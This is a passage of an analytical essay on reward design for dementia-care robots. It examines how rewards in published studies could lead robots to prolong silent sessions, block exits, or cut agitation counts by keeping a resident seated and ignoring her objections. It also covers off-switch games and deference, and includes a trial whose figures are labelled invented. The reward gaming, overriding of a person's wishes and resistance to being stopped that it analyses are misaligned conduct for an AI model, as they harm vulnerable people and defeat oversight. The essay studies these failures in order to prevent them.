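The instructions for reading the shopper's state add to the problem by defining confusion as "Observable frustration, which might be subtle or pronounced". A man who is annoyed that the robot keeps asking about something he has already done would count as confused. The paper reports that the learned policy gives a confused shopper a hint, so he could be asked about it yet again. (The hint is an odd choice anyway, because by the paper's own probabilities an instruction clears up confusion 95% of the time and a hint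 only 40%.) Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a similar error, in which the robot mistook a reasonable question about what to do next for forgetfulness.

One strength of the reward is that it gives the robot a strong reason to bring a disengaged shopper back into the task. The per-step penalty for disengagement is only a fifth of the penalty for anger, which on its own might favour a withdrawn shopper over an angry one, but neither can finish a subtask.

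### Fifty rounds of silence

The second robot leads reminiscence sessions, in which it shows the person photographs or other reminders of the past and asks about them. It tracks whether the person's last answer was relevant, irrelevant or missing, whether their mood is negative, neutral or positive, and whether they are confused. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states. The robot can ask an easy, moderate or difficult question, repeat or explain the question, or comfort the person.

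| What happens in a round | Points |
|---|---|
| No answer | −2 |
| Irrelevant answer | +0.3; +0.75 after a moderate question; +1.75 after a difficult one |
| Relevant answer | +0.75; +2 after a moderate question; +3 after a difficult one |
| Negative, neutral or positive mood | −3, +1 or +2 |
| Confused or not confused | −2.5 or +2 |
| Session stops early | −200 |
| Session reaches 50 rounds or gets through all its reminders | +15 |

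The reward also includes a bonus for each new reminder, but the paper does not give its size. The sums here leave out this bonus and, unless stated otherwise, ignore the discount.

If a woman sits through a session in silence, in a neutral mood and not confused, the robot earns −2 + 1 + 2 = 1 point each round. After 50 rounds it has 50 points, and the completion bonus brings the total to 65.

Now suppose a man enjoys the conversation. He gives relevant answers to moderate questions, in a good mood and with no confusion, so the robot earns 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 points each round. After ten rounds he has had enough and leaves. The robot's total is 60 − 200 = −140.

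The man's session could not happen in the simulator. According to the 2021 paper, a session ends when it reaches 50 rounds, when the robot has used 15 reminders, or when the person chooses to stop. But the robot offers the choice to stop, continue or change the subject only after two rounds in a row with confusion or a negative mood. Zhao and colleagues do not define "early stop", but the person's choice to stop is the only thing in the 2021 simulator that could cause one.

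The simulator does allow a session in which the man becomes upset after his ten good rounds and says nothing for two rounds. Each silent round scores −2 − 3 + 2 = −3 points. If he then accepts the offer to stop, the session totals 60 − 6 − 200 = −146 points.

Zhao and colleagues could defend the penalty for early stops within their simulator, where people stop only after repeated distress, so a robot that avoids early stops has to avoid distressing them. Outside the simulator, people also stop because they are tired or hungry, or because their daughter has arrived. The size of the penalty is also hard to defend. The robot loses 7.5 points for each round in which a person is silent, upset and confused, so it would take 27 such rounds for it to lose more points than it does for one early stop.

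The robot chooses questions and cannot simply choose the silent session over the happy one. In the simulator, easier questions make relevant answers more likely. A long, happy conversation scores highest, since 50 rounds at 6 points each plus the bonus come to 315. The comparison between the silent and happy sessions matters most for someone who rarely answers, whatever the robot asks, because the robot would then score best by keeping that person in the session to the end.

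The team's own evaluation would not have caught the problem either. The team classed sessions with a total below 50 as poor, so the silent woman's session, at 65, would have passed, and both versions of the man's would have failed. The team also treated the share of sessions that lasted at least 40 rounds as a sign of success.

### The missing way out

After training, Zhao and colleagues gave the learned policy to GPT-5, which played the robot in a demonstration. Their written instructions contain a list of 18 numbers, one for each state, and tell the model always to take its action from the list and never to invent one. Decoded, the list says:

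| Person's last answer | Negative mood | Neutral mood | Positive mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or irrelevant, not confused | Comfort | Easy question | Easy question |
| Relevant, not confused | Comfort | Easy question | Moderate question |
| None or irrelevant, confused | Explain | Explain | Explain |
| Relevant, confused | Repeat | Explain | Explain |

The instructions also define an action called "give choice", but its number is missing from the list, so the robot never takes it. Even if it did, it would use the suggested wording to ask whether the person would prefer option A or option B, and the instructions don't require stopping to be one of the options.

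If a woman calmly said, "I'd like to go now," the robot would probably class this as an irrelevant answer in a neutral mood and ask her an easy question. If she sounded upset, it would comfort her and suggest a lighter topic. If it judged her confused, it would explain its last question and ask her to try again. The policy gives her no way to end the session, though GPT-5 might break its instructions and say goodbye.

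This was probably an oversight. During training, a fixed rule made the robot offer the choice whenever distress persisted, so it never had to learn when to do so, and the learned table covers only the other six actions. The researchers copied the table into GPT-5's instructions but left out the rule. The instructions also have no step for counting bad rounds in a row, which the rule would need.

The 2021 paper let people choose to exit, to give them a sense of control. A demonstration with no real patients didn't need that choice, but leaving it out removed a protection without any change to the reward.

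### Rewriting the penalty for stopping

The simplest fix to the reward is to remove the 200-point penalty whenever the person chooses to stop. In the second session in the table below, the man has ten good rounds and two bad ones. In the third, he has the same twelve rounds, but when the robot offers him a choice, he picks a new subject and then sits in silence until round 50.

| Session | Published reward | Without the stop penalty |
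|---|---|---|
| 50 silent, neutral rounds | 65 | 65 |
| Ten good rounds, two bad ones, then he stops | −146 | 54 |
| The same twelve rounds, then 38 silent, neutral ones | 107 | 107 |
| 50 good rounds | 315 | 315 |

With this change, a pleasant conversation no longer counts as a disaster when the man chooses to end it. The robot would still have good reason not to drive him away, because each further good round is worth 6 points.

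But without the discount, the silent session still scores higher than the short, mostly happy one, by 65 to 54. With the discount of 0.95 per round that the robot uses in training, later rounds count for much less, and the short session scores higher, by about 45 to 20. Between the second and third sessions, keeping the man there in silence scores higher than letting him go in both cases, by 107 to 54 without the discount and by about 55 to 45 with it. As long as a silent, neutral round earns a point, the robot gains by prolonging the session.

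A designer could increase the penalty for a person's silence, but the robot might then learn to avoid asking questions. *A Simulated Experiment to Explore Robotic Dialogue Strategies for People with Dementia* (Yuan, Sadovnik and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier robot, from some of the same researchers, whose reward carries this risk. The robot answers a person's repeated questions and can then ask one of its own. It earns 1 point if the person gives a relevant answer to an easy question and 0.5 if the answer is irrelevant. It loses 0.2 if the person does not answer, but loses nothing if it does not ask.

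The most engaged simulated person with severe dementia gives a relevant answer 4% of the time, an irrelevant one 8% of the time, and otherwise doesn't answer. So an easy question earns the robot, on average, 0.04 + 0.04 − 0.176, or about −0.1 points. The robot learned to ask this person as seldom as the designers allowed, after one question in ten. It kept asking people with milder dementia, who were more likely to reply. A reminiscence robot that lost points for silence and could end sessions freely might likewise cut short its sessions with the people who have the fewest others to talk to.

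Another option is to reward the robot for changes in the person's state instead of paying it for every round. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, do this with a text-only carer that practises on a simulated patient. Software rates the patient's distress from 0 to 3 after each turn, with crying or covering the ears rated 3. The carer earns the previous rating minus the new one. Over a whole conversation, these differences add up to the first rating minus the last:

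(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ) = D₀ − Dₙ

If distress falls from 2 to 0, the carer earns 2 points whether it takes three turns or thirty. Sitting in neutral silence earns nothing, so the carer has no reason to prolong it. In training, Song and colleagues convert the points into rankings against other attempts at the same conversation, so the sum holds only approximately.

They also reward falls in resistance to care, rated in the same way, which raises the problem of the quiet resident again. Suppose a woman refuses her lunch, and her resistance is rated 3. It could fall to 0 because the carer finds out that she would rather have soup, or because she gives up after the fifth request. Either way, the carer earns 3 points. The carer may use any of ten approaches, including "therapeutic fibbing", and the reward does not depend on which one it chose, so a comforting falsehood can earn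 points just as an honest answer can.

Song and colleagues add two protections. An AI judge scores each whole conversation for person-centred care, progress with the task and the patient's state at the end. A second check cancels all the points for a conversation, and imposes a penalty, if it finds anything unsafe or any coercion that made the patient more distressed or resistant. In 200 test scenarios, such violations occurred in 2.1% of conversations, compared with 6.8% for the same system without the check. But if the woman gives in quietly, the rule on coercion does not apply, and only a lower score from the judge could reduce the carer's points.

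## Testing whether the robot improves the life or only the score

Suppose the home where the woman goes to the door at four o'clock tries a robot. It can talk, play music, walk with her or suggest that she sit down, and it is rewarded when her agitation count falls. Staff can't tell from the count whether she is better off. They can learn much more from a small trial that also measures things the robot isn't rewarded for.

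### Before the robot starts

Staff should first write down what the count leaves out and how a robot could lower it without helping the person with dementia. Manheim calls this "pre-gaming" and recommends it for any metric. For a robot meant to calm people, it gives staff a list of things to log.

| How the robot could lower the count | What to log |
|---|---|
| It talks her back into her chair whenever she gets up | Minutes on her feet, and falls |
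| It changes the subject when she objects | Refusals, and how many the robot or staff honoured |
| It decides for her what happens next | Choices offered |
| It fills every silence with talk or video | Speech that she starts |
| It keeps her occupied, so people stop coming | Minutes with staff and visitors |

Each entry needs a definition. A refusal might count as honoured if the robot or carer stops and doesn't ask again for half an hour. Staff need the number of refusals as well as the share honoured, since she may refuse less because she has given up. A choice should count only if "neither" is one of the options. The count of times she starts speaking should exclude cries of distress, because otherwise relieving her distress would lower the count. The measure of time with people should exclude washing and dressing, which would happen anyway.

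Staff should then record a baseline for at least two weeks without the robot, long enough to include good and bad days. They should log the same things at the same hours as they will once the robot is introduced.

At least one measure must be held out, so that the robot neither trains on it nor sees it. The resident's own QoL-AD ratings would suit, as long as she can still answer. The supplier shouldn't see them during the trial either. Manheim warns that secrecy becomes less effective as people work out what earns rewards. A held-out measure can also become a target by accident. If the home tries ten versions of the robot and keeps the one with the best self-ratings, it has selected partly for luck and needs new ratings to judge that version.

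Some of the evidence should come from observers who don't know whether the robot is active. They could watch short video clips, in random order, in which the robot is out of frame. Or the robot could stay in the room throughout and follow a simple fixed routine in the comparison weeks, much as the PARO trial used a seal with its robotics switched off. The observers should also guess which clips come from weeks when the robot was active, and if they are right far more than half the time, the blinding failed.

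Before the trial begins, the home should also decide what results would stop it. Any session should end as soon as the woman shows that she wants it to, and an injury linked to the robot should end the trial. For slower harms, the home should set numerical thresholds. It might ask a nurse to examine her if her walking or unprompted speech averages 25% below baseline over two weeks, and withdraw the robot if either averages 40% below.

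The baseline shows whether such thresholds are sensible. If she spends 50 minutes on her feet on an average afternoon, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 15 minutes, the typical error of a 14-day average is 15 ÷ √14, or about 4 minutes. The difference between two such averages has a typical error of about 5.7 minutes, so chance alone would rarely produce a fall of more than 11 minutes. Falls of 25% (12.5 minutes) and 40% (20 minutes) both exceed that. Someone other than the supplier or the manager who bought the robot should apply these rules.

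Finally, the plan should include a period in which staff take the robot away. If the robot caused the changes, at least some of them should reverse. But Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021), in *Somebody That I Used to Know*, warn that people with dementia may become so attached to a personalized robot that losing it distresses them. If she becomes more agitated after the robot leaves, it may have been helping her, or she may only miss it. To ease the loss, staff could shorten its visits over several days and offer her company at the hours when it used to come.

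### An invented eight-week trial

All the figures in this table are invented. The self-ratings and the daughter's ratings are QoL-AD totals, and each self-rating is the average score from three interviews.

| Invented results | Weeks 1–2, no robot | Weeks 3–4, robot | Weeks 5–6, robot | Weeks 7–8, no robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agitation episodes per afternoon (the reward) | 12 | 8 | 6 | 11 |
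| Daughter's rating | 28 | 30 | 32 | 29 |
| Self-rating (held out) | 34 | 33 | 34 | 34 |
| Remarks she starts per afternoon | 20 | 14 | 9 | 15 |
| Minutes on her feet per afternoon | 50 | 35 | 22 | 40 |
| Refusals honoured | 8 of 10 | 7 of 14 | 3 of 8 | 9 of 11 |
| Choices offered per afternoon | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Minutes with people per afternoon | 60 | 48 | 35 | 52 |
| Time passive or withdrawn (blind observers) | 30% | 41% | 55% | 36% |

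Agitation halved, and the daughter rated her mother's life four points higher, but by weeks 5–6 the woman was walking and starting conversations less than half as much as before. A supplier who reported only the first two rows could claim a success.

Most of her agitation episodes consist of pacing or trying the door, so they happen while she is up. She had about 14 episodes per hour on her feet in weeks 1–2 and about 16 in weeks 5–6. The count fell because she spent less time on her feet, not because she was calmer when she was up.

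Sitting more would be fine if she had found something she preferred to pacing. But the blinded observers recorded her as passive or withdrawn for over half the time, which counts against this. It also counts against this that staff honoured 80% of her refusals before the robot came, while staff and the robot honoured only 38% in weeks 5–6, when she was also refusing less often.

Her unchanged self-ratings are weak evidence either way. Even with three interviews in each period, a real change of up to about five points could go unnoticed. She may also rate her life as highly as before because she now expects less of it. The daughter's rating may have risen because her visits became easier.

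On these figures, the nurse would have examined the woman after week 4, when walking and speech had both fallen by 30%. The robot would have had to be removed after week 6 in any case. It should not return until its designers have changed how it responds when she gets up.

### Ruling out innocent explanations

Illness, advancing dementia or a new drug could also make someone quieter and less mobile, so staff must check for each.

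A urinary infection, constipation or a painful hip can reduce both walking and talking within days. The nurse should check for these as soon as the figures drop, because the evidence may be gone by the end of the trial. If she finds an infection, staff should treat it and restart the comparison once the woman has recovered.

Dementia usually progresses more slowly, and the decline wouldn't reverse when the robot left. In the example, her walking recovered from 22 minutes to 40, which suggests the robot had reduced it. It didn't return to 50, perhaps because the disease had advanced, weeks of sitting had weakened her legs, or she still expected someone to send her back to her chair. Care notes from the months before the trial would show whether she was already slowing down.

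Staff should compare the medication chart, including doses given only when needed, with the trial dates. A sedative started in week 3 would explain nearly everything in the table. The doctor should avoid optional drug changes during the trial but never delay treatment the resident needs. Staff should also note other changes, such as a favourite care worker's holiday or a friend's move to another home.

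The best protection against coincidence is to repeat the comparison. Suppose the home runs six fortnights and randomly picks three in which the robot is active. There are 20 ways to choose three fortnights out of six, so if the robot has no effect, the chance that it was active in exactly her three worst fortnights for walking is 1 in 20. The comparison assumes that the robot's effects don't carry over from one fortnight to the next, which is doubtful if she has learned to stay seated. A recovery after the robot is withdrawn is therefore good evidence that it caused the decline, but it may have caused the decline even if she doesn't recover.

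### What the extra measurement costs

For this one resident, 12 half-hour interviews take six hours. If blind observers watch 20 five-minute clips from each fortnight, that adds nearly seven hours, and five minutes a day for the log adds almost five. The total is about 17 hours over eight weeks, before anyone analyses the results. Kubota and colleagues point out that carers are already overburdened and that monitoring an adaptive robot gives them one more thing to do. In a short-staffed home, the measurement might take staff time away from the visits it is meant to count.

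Manheim advises matching the effort to the stakes, so a robot that only reads out the lunch menu doesn't need a trial like this. Manheim also advises looking for data that already exist. The home has its medication charts, falls records and visitors' book, and it could limit observation to the hour from four to five.

The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. Counting the remarks she starts means recording her. It probably also means recording her visitors and the woman at the next table, who may not have agreed to it. Kubota and colleagues worry about systems that collect personal data for months, combine it with other data and use it to predict behaviour. The home could keep cameras out of bedrooms and bathrooms, store the counts but delete the recordings, and give the supplier access to neither.

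### Limits, targets and penalties

Designers can also make bad results less likely from the start, for example by forbidding certain actions outright instead of subtracting points for them, so that no gain in calm can make up for such an action. The safety check on Song and colleagues' text-only carer, which cancels all the points for an unsafe conversation, comes close to this.

Limits work only against harms that someone has foreseen. In the earlier example of five responses to a woman who keeps getting up, the robot chose a recliner she couldn't leave. If the designer forbids the recliner, the robot will talk her back to her chair instead. This lowers the count to 3, but makes her afternoon worth 3 out of 10, which is still worse than the staff's average of 5.7. Laidlaw and colleagues note more generally that constraints shift the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing good constraints.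 A limit can also become a target. Manheim cites a safety expert's observation that airlines came to aim for the legal maximum of working hours for flight crews. Similarly, a robot that is allowed to repeat a request twice might always do so.

The designer can also set a "good enough" target, so that the robot gains nothing by lowering the count below 6. In the earlier example, a robot that followed this rule still used the recliner on a quarter of her afternoons, and her average afternoon was worth 4.5. Forbidding the recliner as well raises the average to (8 + 6 + 3) ÷ 3, or 5.7, the same as the staff achieve. If the designer also forbids talking her back to her chair, the average rises to 7, above what the staff achieve. Such targets therefore work best together with limits on what the robot may do, and someone still has to choose a level that is good enough for her as well as for the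 staff.

Designers can penalize a robot for departing from good human care without listing every harm. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty with a simulated insulin controller whose reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. On patient health, where scores closer to zero are better, the ordinary controller scored −73. Training on the flawed reward alone produced a score of −599, and adding the best penalty improved it to −48. A penalty that compared only actions, and not the resulting blood sugar, produced −75, because giving slightly too little insulin at each step adds up to dangerous blood sugar levels. Harm could build up in the same way if a robot slightly discouraged every attempt to stand.

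Penalizing a robot for straying from an ordinary policy has problems even in simulation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) found that robots trained this way still reached some situations that never occurred under the ordinary policy, because the network that estimated how far they had strayed had received too little training. Liu and colleagues instead trained the robot to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that would still fit an assumed correlation with the flawed one. This gave better worst-case results than the penalty and competitive average results. But the designer still has to guess the correlation, and detecting very rare situations remains an open problem.

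The robot's designers could compare it only with afternoons that blinded observers rated highly, so that poor care doesn't become its standard. But those may be the afternoons when a skilled carer did something no robot can do.

### A panel of measures

The robot's reward could also combine several measures. If it depends on whichever measure is doing worst, a gain in calm can't make up for a loss of walking. Combining measures helps only if they fail in different ways. Manheim gives the example that testing pupils in more subjects does nothing to stop cheating if they cheat on every test. Similarly, sedating someone with dementia would improve an agitation count, a staff rating and hours of sleep, so combining them would offer little protection.

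Evidence from language models also gives reason for caution. When Liu and colleagues compared their method with an ensemble, which combines several learned rewards, the ensemble improved the true reward only to a limited extent.

The robot can exploit any measure added to the panel. If it earns points for the remarks she starts, it could give vague answers so that she has to ask again. If it earns points for her time on her feet, it could send her on pointless errands. At least one measure must therefore stay outside the panel, however good the panel looks.

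### Goals set with the person

None of the standard questionnaires has a question about whether this woman helped to cook dinner. Goal attainment scaling could include one, because each person gets a separate scale. She, her daughter and a trained helper would choose three to five goals and describe in advance what progress and decline would look like. Her starting level scores 0. If she now helps in the kitchen once a week, helping twice a week might score +1, four times +2, less than once a week −1, and never −2.

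A formula then combines the goals. With n equally important goals and scores x, the version used in dementia research is

T = 50 + 10 × Σx ÷ √(0.7n + 0.3n²).

A total of 50 means no change. If she scores +2 for cooking, +1 for phoning her daughter and −1 for sleep, her total is 50 + 20 ÷ 2.19, or about 59.

The best recent evidence comes from NIDUS-Family, an English trial with 302 pairs of people with dementia and family carers. All the pairs set goals, and two-thirds also had six to eight support sessions by phone or video, with follow-up calls. After two years, the supported group's goal scores were 8.7 points higher (Yilmaz, Vickerstaff and colleagues, 2026, *A new psychosocial goal-setting and manualised support intervention for independence in dementia*). For someone with three goals, that is about one level higher on two of them. Carers still considered 78% of the goals relevant, although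 fewer than half of the pairs remained in the study.

*Measuring what matters* (Budgett, Demnitz-King and colleagues, 2026) reports almost perfect agreement (0.99) between the carers' scores and those of the trial's facilitators. This suggests the scores are reliable, but the facilitators had discussed the goals with the families, so both sets of scores could be wrong in the same way.

It is less clear that reaching the goals made life better for the person with dementia. The correlation between goal scores and changes in DEMQOL-Proxy was 0.20 at six months and 0.15 at a year. Yilmaz and colleagues found no significant difference in quality of life between the groups at 18 months. *A psychosocial goal-setting and manualised support intervention for independence in dementia (NIDUS-Family)*, which reports the one-year results, found a difference on only one standard scale, daily functioning,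 and it favoured the comparison group. The researchers suggest that personal goals may pick up changes that general questionnaires miss. That is plausible, but the carers scored the goals and knew whether they had received the extra support.

Some of the goals were for the carers themselves. Of the 1,043 goals sorted in *Personalized goals of people living with dementia and family carers*, 324 (31%) fell into four new groups, which Budgett and colleagues describe as the carer's own mood, breaks, behaviour and sleep. When the person with dementia lacked the capacity to take part, the carer's input took priority, according to the review *Achieving Family-Integrated Care for Older Patients*. These goals are worthwhile, but a robot rewarded for them might help the carer at the expense of the person with dementia, as it did when it trained on a daughter's ratings. A designer should therefore score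 the carer's goals separately from those of the person with dementia. The goals also need regular review, because within months a person may forget a goal or become unable to reach it.

### When the robot gets to know someone

Kubota and colleagues accept that care robots need to adapt to each person, since dementia differs so much between people, but they describe four risks.

A care robot can misjudge the person it cares for. Most learning methods assume that preferences and abilities stay constant, but many people with dementia become more confused or anxious late in the day. A new robot also has no data about its user, so it has to experiment, and a failed experiment may frighten the person. Software that analyzes faces is less accurate for people with dementia than for other older adults.

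The other three risks can grow as the robot gets better at its job. It may override what the person wants for the sake of their health. It may be such good company that the person prefers it to people, or that carers feel free to stay away. Or its developer may use what the robot learns to sell the person things, or make the robot hard to switch off. The logs of refusals and of time with people would show some of this, but not who profits from the conversations.

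Personalization also limits what a trial can prove. After two months with different residents, two robots of the same model may behave quite differently, so a good result with one resident is weak evidence of how the other robot treats another. A major software update is also a reason to test again.

### Deferring to people

Designers can make the robot uncertain about what people want and let it learn from them, instead of giving it a fixed objective. Researchers call this an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one goal that only the person knows. Earlier studies used tiny problems with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended the approach to an environment with roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

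*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) explains why such a machine would let someone stop it. Suppose a robot estimates that playing a video is equally likely to be worth +6 or −4 to the woman. Playing it without asking is worth 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks first and she always judges correctly, she accepts the video when it is worth +6 and refuses it when it is worth −4. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3 on average, so the robot does best by deferring to her.

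This reasoning depends on how reliable the robot thinks her choices are. If she chooses correctly with probability q, asking is worth 0.5 × 6q − 0.5 × 4(1 − q), or 5q − 2. That is more than 1, the value of playing the video without asking, only when q is above 0.6. A robot that put her reliability at 50% would play the video whatever she said. If it were certain that the video was worth +6, it would ignore her unless she was never wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result. When people are not perfectly rational, a robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want, and even that may not be enough.

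Deference can fail even when the person is perfectly rational. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a user knows which operating system a computer runs, and the assistant knows which system a piece of code fits. Because neither knows both, the best joint plan may be for the assistant to run some code without asking. A care robot might likewise detect that the corridor floor is wet, while only the woman knows that she needs the toilet. The robot should then tell her about the floor before she decides.

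A robot can also change what people want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change over time, but only in a sequence fixed before the game begins. It proves that learning faces fundamental limits when preferences adapt during the game. If a robot discourages the woman from leaving her chair until she no longer wants to, it is then satisfying a preference it helped to create.

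### Whose objection counts

These models usually have one person giving the corrections, but a care robot has several, and they disagree. *Robots for Joy, Robots for Sorrow*, by Moharana, Panduro and colleagues, describes workshops in which 13 family carers designed robots. One man's wife had dementia, diabetes and cancer. Her stomach was upset, and popsicles were the only food she enjoyed. They made her so happy that she wanted more than ten a day. He imagined a robot that would bring her a few and then firmly refuse, so that it would be the "bad guy" and he wouldn't have to argue with her. Other carers wanted robots to take over more of the contact in the later stages of dementia.

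The robot would have to refuse her if it deferred to the husband, but doing what she wants would make her ill. Kubota and colleagues discuss the same case and reject both giving her full control and simply overruling her. The robot could explain the limit or suggest something else she likes, though they acknowledge that distracting her also restricts her autonomy.

In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) propose that the robot weigh each side's reasons. Each argument gets a weight from 0 to 1, and a formula turns the balance of support and attack into a strength for each option. Their example is a carer and an older person who disagree during a frailty assessment. In the case of the woman at the door, suppose her daughter's argument for staying seated has a weight of 0.8 and the woman's objection has a weight of 0.6. Staying seated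 then scores 0.52 and walking 0.48. If the woman's objection has a weight of 0.9 instead, walking scores slightly higher. The method makes the decision easy to inspect, but whoever sets the weights largely decides the result.

If the robot treats her objection as a symptom and gives it no weight, staying seated has the higher value, 0.70 against 0.30. The same mistake undermines the off-switch argument, because each protest then counts as further evidence that she is confused and can be ignored. Even if she is right about the locked door, she has no way to tell the robot. If protests also raise the agitation count, the robot is rewarded for preventing them.

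A safer rule treats stopping the robot differently from asking it to do something. Anyone, including the woman, can stop what it is doing to her, and her family's approval doesn't override her objection. The robot may refuse her request for an eleventh popsicle if her doctor and family have set a limit, involving her as far as possible. If she is about to walk into traffic, the robot should call someone at once. It may block her way until they arrive only if the home has agreed to that exception in advance. When she and her daughter disagree about anything less urgent, someone who doesn't benefit from keeping her quiet should decide.

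The log should also record objections separately from agitation, and the reward should exclude them. Kubota and colleagues note that people with dementia may withdraw consent through signs of distress as well as in words, so the robot has to stop when someone who can no longer speak shows distress. Sometimes the distress will have another cause, such as a toothache. Whenever the robot stops, it should therefore fetch a carer to look for the cause and record whether the objection was justified. Those records are a better guide to the person's judgement than the diagnosis is, but they depend on the home having a carer free to come.
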